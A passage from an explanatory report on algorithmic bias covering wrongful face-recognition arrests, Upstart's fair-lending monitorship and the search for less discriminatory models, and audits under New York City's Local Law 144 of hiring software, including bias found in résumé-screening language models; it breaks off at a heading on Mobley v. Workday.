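The best-known American case shows how supporting evidence can fail. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. The police then put him in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had only watched the video picked him out. Williams was in the line-up because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the pictures was likely to choose him, and the contractor's choice was weak confirmation of the match. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a face match and a photo line-up.

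Detroit has since tightened its rules. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, officers may run searches only in cases of violent crime or home invasion, and a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest. The rules protect people chiefly by making searches rare. In one year the force ran nine, and one produced a lead. All nine were for Black males, so any wrong matches would have fallen mainly on Black men, though this alone doesn't prove bias because Detroit is a mostly Black city.

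British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because forces would have to notice and report such arrests, and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match.

At least one man whom a face search wrongly flagged as a suspect has since come forward. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, who says police took his custody photograph in 2021, when he was attacked on a night out and they mistook him for a suspect. They released him, but his picture remained available to search. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they released without charge, and the inspectorate found in 2026 that forces still held custody photographs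 they should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches without any change to the algorithm.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, has also produced mistakes. The Metropolitan Police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, after cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he brought a legal case against the force.

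### Do newer algorithms solve the problem?

Defenders of face recognition object that the laboratory tested old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated it several times since. It also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, has found very small differences between groups in the most accurate ones.

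CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, says that the top-performing system in March 2025 was 358 times as likely to produce a false match for a West African woman over 65 as for an Eastern European man between 35 and 50. A ratio this large can accompany a small absolute difference. If a system wrongly matches one man in a million and 358 women in a million, the two rates differ by less than 0.04 percentage points. That difference hardly matters in a small search, but over millions of comparisons the few errors would fall overwhelmingly on the women.

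Britain has already chosen replacement software from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and found that every true match scored at least 3,981 and every wrong candidate at most 3,051. With any threshold between these scores, the software made no mistakes for any group. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for this exception, because a perfect predictor can meet every standard of fairness at once.

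Outside that range, the new algorithm's false positive rates still differ far less between groups than the old one's. At a threshold where 10 per cent of all searches for people outside the database return somebody, the false positive rate is 15.6 per cent for Black women, twice the 7.8 per cent for white men. At the old algorithm's nearest comparable setting, where the overall rate was 13 per cent, the rate for Black women was 24 times that for white men.

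So the objection is largely right about the technology, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes too far in calling the new algorithm "without bias". In police use, poor photographs would lower the scores of true matches and a database of 19 million would contain closer lookalikes, so the gap between the scores of true and false matches could disappear. The test was also small. If one Black woman in 20 were prone to a false match, a sample of 60 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

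Results from live recognition are mixed. The Metropolitan Police say that cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million people with one false alert, but the force had not released the full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

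### Who will control the threshold?

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to come into use in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could start using the algorithm in 2027. The delay matters because the police run thousands of searches every week.

The government also announced in November that it would write a specific law. Police technology would have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to ban a force from using a system. The watchdog would also take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

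The old algorithm was also independently tested, and police chiefs had the results when they lowered the threshold again. The law already required them to have "due regard" to equality, but that duty sets no maximum gap between groups, and neither does the announcement of the new law. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises to base the initial settings on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the results, but leaves later changes to the police as "a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs could therefore again accept more false matches to get more leads. The government's planned legal code of practice for police could prevent this by requiring a new bias test and the watchdog's approval before anyone changes the threshold.

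## Upstart's lending model: the search for a less discriminatory alternative

Britain's replacement face-search software narrowed the gaps between groups because it was more accurate. A lender may be able to narrow such gaps without improving accuracy, because developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but reject different applicants. If so, much of the gap in a deployed model is avoidable, even though the proofs about COMPAS rule out exact equality on every measure.

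Upstart, an American lending platform, let independent experts test this idea on its model from late 2020 to early 2024. They found a version that they estimated would have approved more Black applicants. The company and the experts could not agree on whether it was accurate enough.

### Three steps in a disparate-impact claim

In a US disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff first shows that a practice, such as using a credit model, disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant must then justify the practice, for example by proving that the model predicts who will default. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

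The third step therefore decides whether a lender may keep a model that is useful but unequal. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law is unsettled on how good the alternative must be. Some courts in employment cases require it to be "equally effective". The federal housing department rejected that wording as too strict for housing, and guidance on credit has worded the requirement in several ways.

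### Equal accuracy, unequal approval

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 50 in group B would repay.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 55 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
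| Would repay, refused | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 25 | 45 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Each model classifies 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. The lender makes 110 loans with either one, and 20 of them go bad. But group B's approval rate is 57 per cent of group A's under Model 1 and 83 per cent under Model 2. A developer who looked only at the totals could pick Model 1 without knowing that Model 2 was possible.

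Such models arise from ordinary choices about inputs, settings and even the random numbers used in training. Suppose that years in the current job and a record of paying rent predict repayment equally well, but people in group B change jobs more often. A model that gives more weight to rent payment history will approve more people in group B.

A more accurate model leaves less room to do this. A perfect model would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B. Approving both groups at the same rate would require at least ten mistakes, such as refusing ten people in group A who would repay, so a model that is right about more than 190 of the 200 people cannot do it.

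Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as U, the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how costly a bad loan is. Equal approval rates are possible without any loss of usefulness only if the current model's U is no higher than

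U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay. Group 1 has the higher share. In the example, with λ set to 1, U* is 0.91 and both models score 0.60. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit rarely matters in practice, because few real models are accurate enough to reach it.

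This calculation refutes a lender's claim that its approval gap is mathematically unavoidable. But because it assumes that someone already knows who will repay, it does not prove that the lender can build a fairer model.

### What the monitor found

Upstart introduced its platform in 2014 and used applicants' education as well as their credit records to predict repayment. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, assisted by statisticians.

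Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) separately required the company to test for unequal effects and research less discriminatory models.

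In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, reported no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age. A close proxy is an input that helps the model solely or largely because it correlates with the protected trait. The monitor could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy.

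Yet the monitor found an approval gap for Black applicants. It divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, which for Black applicants was non-Hispanic white applicants, and required a search for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90. A lender that approved 50 per cent of white applicants, for example, would have to search if it approved fewer than 45 per cent of Black applicants. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in 2021 and again in early 2022, though the monitor kept the exact figures confidential. No other group it tested had a ratio below 0.90. The monitor added that such gaps are not unusual in credit models and do not by themselves prove a violation. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap was "an industry-wide challenge" produced by decades of racial inequity.

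To search for alternatives, the experts removed inputs in many combinations, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it each time. They then compared the results on accuracy and on approval rates. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes two candidates in detail:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
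| Error measure (lower is better) | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Both models would have raised the approval rate for Black applicants. Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, which Model 2 apparently did not. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the original, so its extra error seems to have come from predicting early repayment, which also affects what investors earn. Model 4 missed more borrowers who would default, but wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as bad.

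The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, although it had not checked whether that model predicted risk less accurately for some groups. But Upstart replaced the model being tested before the monitor finished, so the monitor asked the company to apply the same method to its later models.

### Race guessed from a name and an address

The monitor had to calculate approval rates by race without knowing anyone's race, because lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not have that information. It relied on estimates that Upstart already used, which combine an applicant's surname with the area where they live to give a probability of belonging to each group. As Relman Colfax explained in 2021, someone with a 50 per cent probability of being Black and 50 per cent of being white counts as half a person in each group. The monitor did not test for gaps affecting American Indian, Alaska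 Native or multiracial applicants, because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

For the remaining groups, the estimates can hide a large gap. Suppose a lender approves 40 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.80. Of 1,000 applicants whose names and addresses give a 70 per cent probability of being Black, it approves 430. Of another 1,000 with a 10 per cent probability, it approves 490. Every applicant in both sets is either Black or white.

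The method assigns Black applicants 70 per cent of the first set's approvals and 10 per cent of the second's. By this estimate, 350 of 800 Black applicants are approved, or 44 per cent, compared with 570 of 1,200 white applicants, or 47.5 per cent. The estimated ratio of the two rates is 0.92, so a lender that searches for alternatives only when the ratio is below 0.90 would not search.

The gap shrinks because the method mixes some white applicants into the Black group and some Black applicants into the white one. The method measures the gap correctly if the lender approves Black and white applicants with the same estimated probability of being Black at equal rates. It understates the gap if the lender approves Black applicants less often than white applicants with similar names and addresses, as in this example, and overstates it if the lender approves them more often.

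### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but they could not agree on how accurate an alternative must be. No model performs equally well on every set of borrowers, so the monitor measured the original model's error on five portions of the data and calculated that the average was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It reasoned that Upstart, by using the model, had accepted any performance in that range. Model 2, at 4.8 points worse, was within the range, and Model 4 was outside it.

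Upstart preferred to compare the two models on the same portions of data. Invented figures show why this matters:

| Portion of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's error | 980 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 990 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 984 | 1,005 | 1,016 | 995 | 1,025 | 1,005 |

The original model's average is uncertain by about 7 points, so the alternative is within the monitor's range. But the alternative is worse on all five portions, by 4 to 6 points. The errors vary mainly because some portions are harder for both models to predict.

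Upstart's method is better for establishing whether a difference in accuracy is real. The monitor's main objection was that it cannot show whether the difference is large enough to matter, but the monitor's range does not measure that very well either. The monitor calculated that testing on 15 portions instead of five would have narrowed the range to about 5 points, although nothing about Upstart's business would have changed. Model 2 would only just have passed, and a larger test might have excluded it.

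It seems more sensible to look at how a lender treats accuracy elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders let a model deteriorate by 5 per cent before they rebuild it. Such a lender could hardly justify rejecting a fairer model over a smaller loss. Upstart has a fairly good case for doing so by this test, because it typically updates its model for gains of as little as one point on its error measure. It also argues that it depends more on accuracy than a bank does, since outside lenders and investors supply its money and could take it elsewhere.

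The estimated loss of profit is weaker support for Upstart than it appears, because it assumes that the original model's predictions are correct. A model that disagrees with them will tend to look worse even if it is right. The estimate also leaves out profits from people whom the original model wrongly refused. The monitor thought there might be many such people, because it found signs that the original model overestimated defaults.

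A loss of accuracy may also disappear when a model is used on new borrowers. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five portions. This evidence is weakened by the experts' use of data from those later loans when choosing which inputs to remove.

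Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied models that help public bodies allocate limited resources and found that making the models fairer reduced their accuracy very little. This held across policy areas, over time, and for different amounts of resources and sizes of protected group. In lending, however, the monitor says that alternatives often score somewhat worse than the original model because developers have optimised the original for the same measure they use to compare the two. Both findings can be true because a loss of accuracy that is too small to matter to a public programme can still matter to an investor.

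When the monitorship ended in March 2024, no court had settled the dispute, and the monitor conceded that one might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender insisting on exactly equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that the lender's testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its approach could still reduce gaps substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified. The company had also developed a new search technique but, because of the cost, planned to use it for approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older method.

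### Gains that vanish on new data

A measured reduction in disparity can be due to chance, just as a measured loss of accuracy can. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with a typical error of 2 points. The best of the 100 will appear to have a gap of about 5 points. Among new applicants, its gap will be about 10 points, because the developer chose the model whose measurement error happened to be most favorable.

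Laufer and colleagues tested how often the improvement found by a search is due to more than luck. They trained thousands of models on two standard datasets, repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people and measured its gap on another set. On a large income dataset, the chosen model's gap was between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the type of model. The chosen models were also slightly more useful for one type, but less useful for another.

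On a much smaller set of German credit records, which had only a tiny initial gap, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data in less than 2 per cent of trials, compared with the 1 per cent expected from picking a model at random.

These results complicate the legal test. A plaintiff who has the lender's past data can nearly always construct a model that appears better than the lender's. For example, a rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data, and everyone in the new data, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no approval gap on the new data. No lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on future applicants.

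A lender may choose between two models that look identical before launch, then find after a year of applications that the one it rejected is fairer. The lender then has good reason to switch, but the finding is poor evidence that it did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for having considered and rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory.

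A regulator also has only limited data to judge whether a better model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a statistical test for this. The judgment is harder in lending because repayment records exist only for people who received loans, so nobody can check whether other applicants would have repaid.

No known method finds the least discriminatory model quickly in every case. Laufer and colleagues prove, however, that someone with full information about the population can efficiently find one that is almost as good. A law that asks for a significant improvement, rather than the best possible model, therefore largely avoids the objection companies might raise that the search would take too much computing.

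### Who should have to search?

Under the usual three steps, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms. Upstart cooperated with its monitor and gave it access that a rejected applicant would not have. The monitor still needed most of two years to identify alternatives, and the model had changed by then.

Developers, by contrast, already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, and could record each version's approval gap with little extra work. Sometimes they can reduce a gap without collecting new data. In research on American tax audits, predicting how much money an audit would recover, rather than just whether there was fraud, reduced the disparity.

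Black and colleagues would therefore require companies to make a reasonable search before using a model. A company would need ways to obtain or estimate applicants' group membership, measure disparities, look for alternatives and decide when to adopt one. It should spend more on the search when the disparities are larger. They find some precedent in the years after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, when several lower courts made employers show that no acceptable alternative existed. Federal guidelines of 1978 also expected employers to look for one.

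A duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives would make lenders look earlier, but it would not have resolved the dispute at Upstart. The company had agreed to search and rejected only the monitor's standard for adopting an alternative. Black and colleagues treat two models as equally accurate if their accuracy differs by less than a threshold that suits the context. Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to set that threshold, so a legislature that created the duty would also have to say who sets the threshold.

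### Federal law in December 2026

Federal policy has moved away from requiring searches for less discriminatory alternatives. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers.

The CFPB's April 2026 rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed disparate impact, also called the "effects test", from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been there since 1977. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB argues that the statute lacks wording found in some other anti-discrimination laws, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains. The National Consumer Law Center replies that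 Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted this liability for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitorship as another way to help underserved applicants, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

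Employment law has changed less. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, are unconstitutional. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes, whatever their likely intent. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the office contrasts such liability with using unequal effects to "smoke out intentional discrimination".

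The opinion does not change Title VII, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says all federal agencies.

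The Justice Department's concern has some merit, because the quickest way to close a gap is to favour one group in individual decisions. The monitor's search at Upstart instead used estimated race to compare finished models, and no applicant's race affected the decision on that applicant. Black and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a search differs from the affirmative action in college admissions that the Supreme Court has struck down. A sceptical court might answer that the developer is still choosing a model for its racial effects.

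Upstart's model, like the health-care algorithm, would probably have passed a test of intent. Under such a test, a lender might even be safer not searching for a fairer model, because one that it found and rejected could be used as evidence against it. Employers face a similar choice. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops may still lose a private lawsuit over a gap it could have found and reduced.

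## New York City's hiring law: what a required bias audit can and cannot find

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for unintentional bias every year and publish the results. The law does not set a standard for acceptable results, and few employers have published their results.

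### A yearly test with no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer is responsible for getting the audit done, even though most employers rent their tools from vendors.

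The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, counting the applicants whom the tool passes on to the next stage. The impact ratio compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability.

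The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool assesses. The employer must explain in the notice how to ask for an alternative process, but need not provide one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

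Employers usually judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so whether a ratio is above or below 0.80 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully. Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet this standard. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

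The impact ratio measures departures from demographic parity and takes no account of who could do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample. A tool that rejected qualified applicants from one group and accepted unqualified ones from the same group could also have a ratio of 1.

### How much can 40 applicants tell an auditor?

Suppose a tool selects 8 of 40 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,600 in the group with the highest selection rate. The rates are 20 and 25 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.80. Selecting one more person from the smaller group would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.70.

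If the tool's long-run selection rate for the smaller group is 20 per cent, the number it selects from 40 people will vary with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.5. Roughly 95 per cent of the time, it will select between 3 and 13 people, which would give a ratio between 0.3 and 1.3. By the same reasoning, an observed ratio of 0.80 is compatible with a true ratio from about 0.3 to 1.3. A method better suited to ratios puts the range at 0.43 to 1.50. By either method, the tool might be selecting the smaller group at less than half the rate of the larger one, or favouring it. With 1,000 applicants in the smaller group, the range would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.92.

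The city has set no standard for statistical significance. It lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the 40 applicants here are 2.4 per cent of the total, so the auditor would have to report their ratio. In one of the city's own illustrations, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave them the only ratio below 0.8. Ratios for such small groups are very unreliable, and one more selection would have raised this one from 0.79 to 0.90. An auditor could also have given these women no ratio under the 2 per cent rule, though the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate.

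### What pooled and missing data can hide

One way to get more data is to combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. The city allows this, and an employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed data of its own or has never used the tool before. The employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. In this invented example, one of them has a serious problem:

| | White applicants | White selected | Black applicants | Black selected | Impact ratio |
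|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 160 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 200 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 1,200 | 480 | 500 | 180 | 0.90 |

Employer B can post the pooled figure of 0.90 on its website even though it selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. This could happen with the same software if Employer B sets a higher cut-off score or uses the tool for a different job.

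Pooling can also produce a gap that no individual employer has. Suppose one firm selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and each selects Black and white applicants at equal rates. If Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to apply to the second firm, the pooled ratio of Black to white selection rates will be below 1.

Using the median causes a similar problem for tools that give scores. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 140 from one group and 60 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

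Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some reports posted by different employers contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Upstart's monitor estimated race from names and addresses, but the city does not let auditors do this, so they leave these applicants out. In the city's illustration, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all. Such extremes are unlikely, but allowing for them, Gerchick and colleagues found that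 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the excluded applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

When there is too little real data, the city accepts test data and sets no requirements for it. About one report in six used test data. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so those audits did not test the tool itself.

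### How few employers published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

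These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and experience and an interview 30 per cent each, needs an audit, but one that gives the same software 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each does not. Few recruiters use explicit weights, so in practice whether a tool is covered depends on how the employer describes its process. If recruiters read only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest, the employer is arguably relying on the score alone at that stage, but an outsider can't see which applications they read.

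Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law exempts software that searches for potential candidates who have not applied for a particular job.

Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool but declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, which suggests that employers may be withholding bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

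Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection does not necessarily contradict this, although 53 per cent of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit that covers every group in the city's illustration has 23 ratios. If 3 per cent of ratios fell below 0.8, independently of each other, about half of such audits would contain at least one. Some of these low ratios would reflect real disparities and others chance, and the published summaries often give too little information to distinguish them.

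### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

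The department relied mainly on complaints, but these rarely reached it. When state auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A better hotline would help only to a limited extent, because an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

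The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including closer reviews of published audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect enforcement to become stricter. A later law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

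### Language models that read résumés

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read a résumé and a job description and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Researchers usually test them for bias by submitting the same résumé under different names, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the name. An audit under Local Law 144 cannot rule out other causes, because it compares real applicants whose qualifications may differ.

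The experiments differ on which groups the models favour. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used more than 500 résumés and nine occupations to test three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11 per cent. These percentages show how often a difference appeared, not how large it was.

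*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. The differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

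These results can all be correct, because the researchers tested different models on different tasks, such as ranking texts by similarity and answering a question about whom to interview. But an employer can't infer from them which groups its own tool favors, especially since developers have replaced most of these models.

Even a gap of 3 percentage points in selection rates matters when thousands of employers use the same model, and a yearly audit could easily miss it. If a tool selects 50 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. An auditor would need about 4,400 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 10 and 7 per cent, the gap is still 3 points, but the ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths.

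A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which an employer can rewrite in minutes. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, a simple instruction not to discriminate worked under artificial conditions but failed when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a request to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An audit based on one set of instructions, or on applicants for one kind of job, may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with another.

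The vendor can also change the underlying model. Local Law 144 requires a new audit after a year, but sets no rule for when a new version needs one. If a vendor replaces the model in March, an employer could still display January's audit in December. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they often could not tell whether the tool had changed, because the reports gave no version number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

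Name-swapping tests suit these models better, because an employer can repeat them after every change without waiting for real applicants. But they are not sufficient either, because a test that changes only names can understate the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race and sex from details such as the college an applicant attended.

### What other states require

Other states have mostly relied on notice and liability for discrimination rather than yearly audits like New York City's. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on job discrimination covers automated systems. They make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and they require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. Illinois has required notice and banned discriminatory uses of AI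 in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado's 2026 act will rely mainly on notice and human review.

Connecticut addressed a different problem in October 2026, when its law began barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Employers there can't escape liability by arguing that the software made the decision. In the largest lawsuit over hiring software, the vendor argues that the employers made the decisions.

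### Mobley v. Workday

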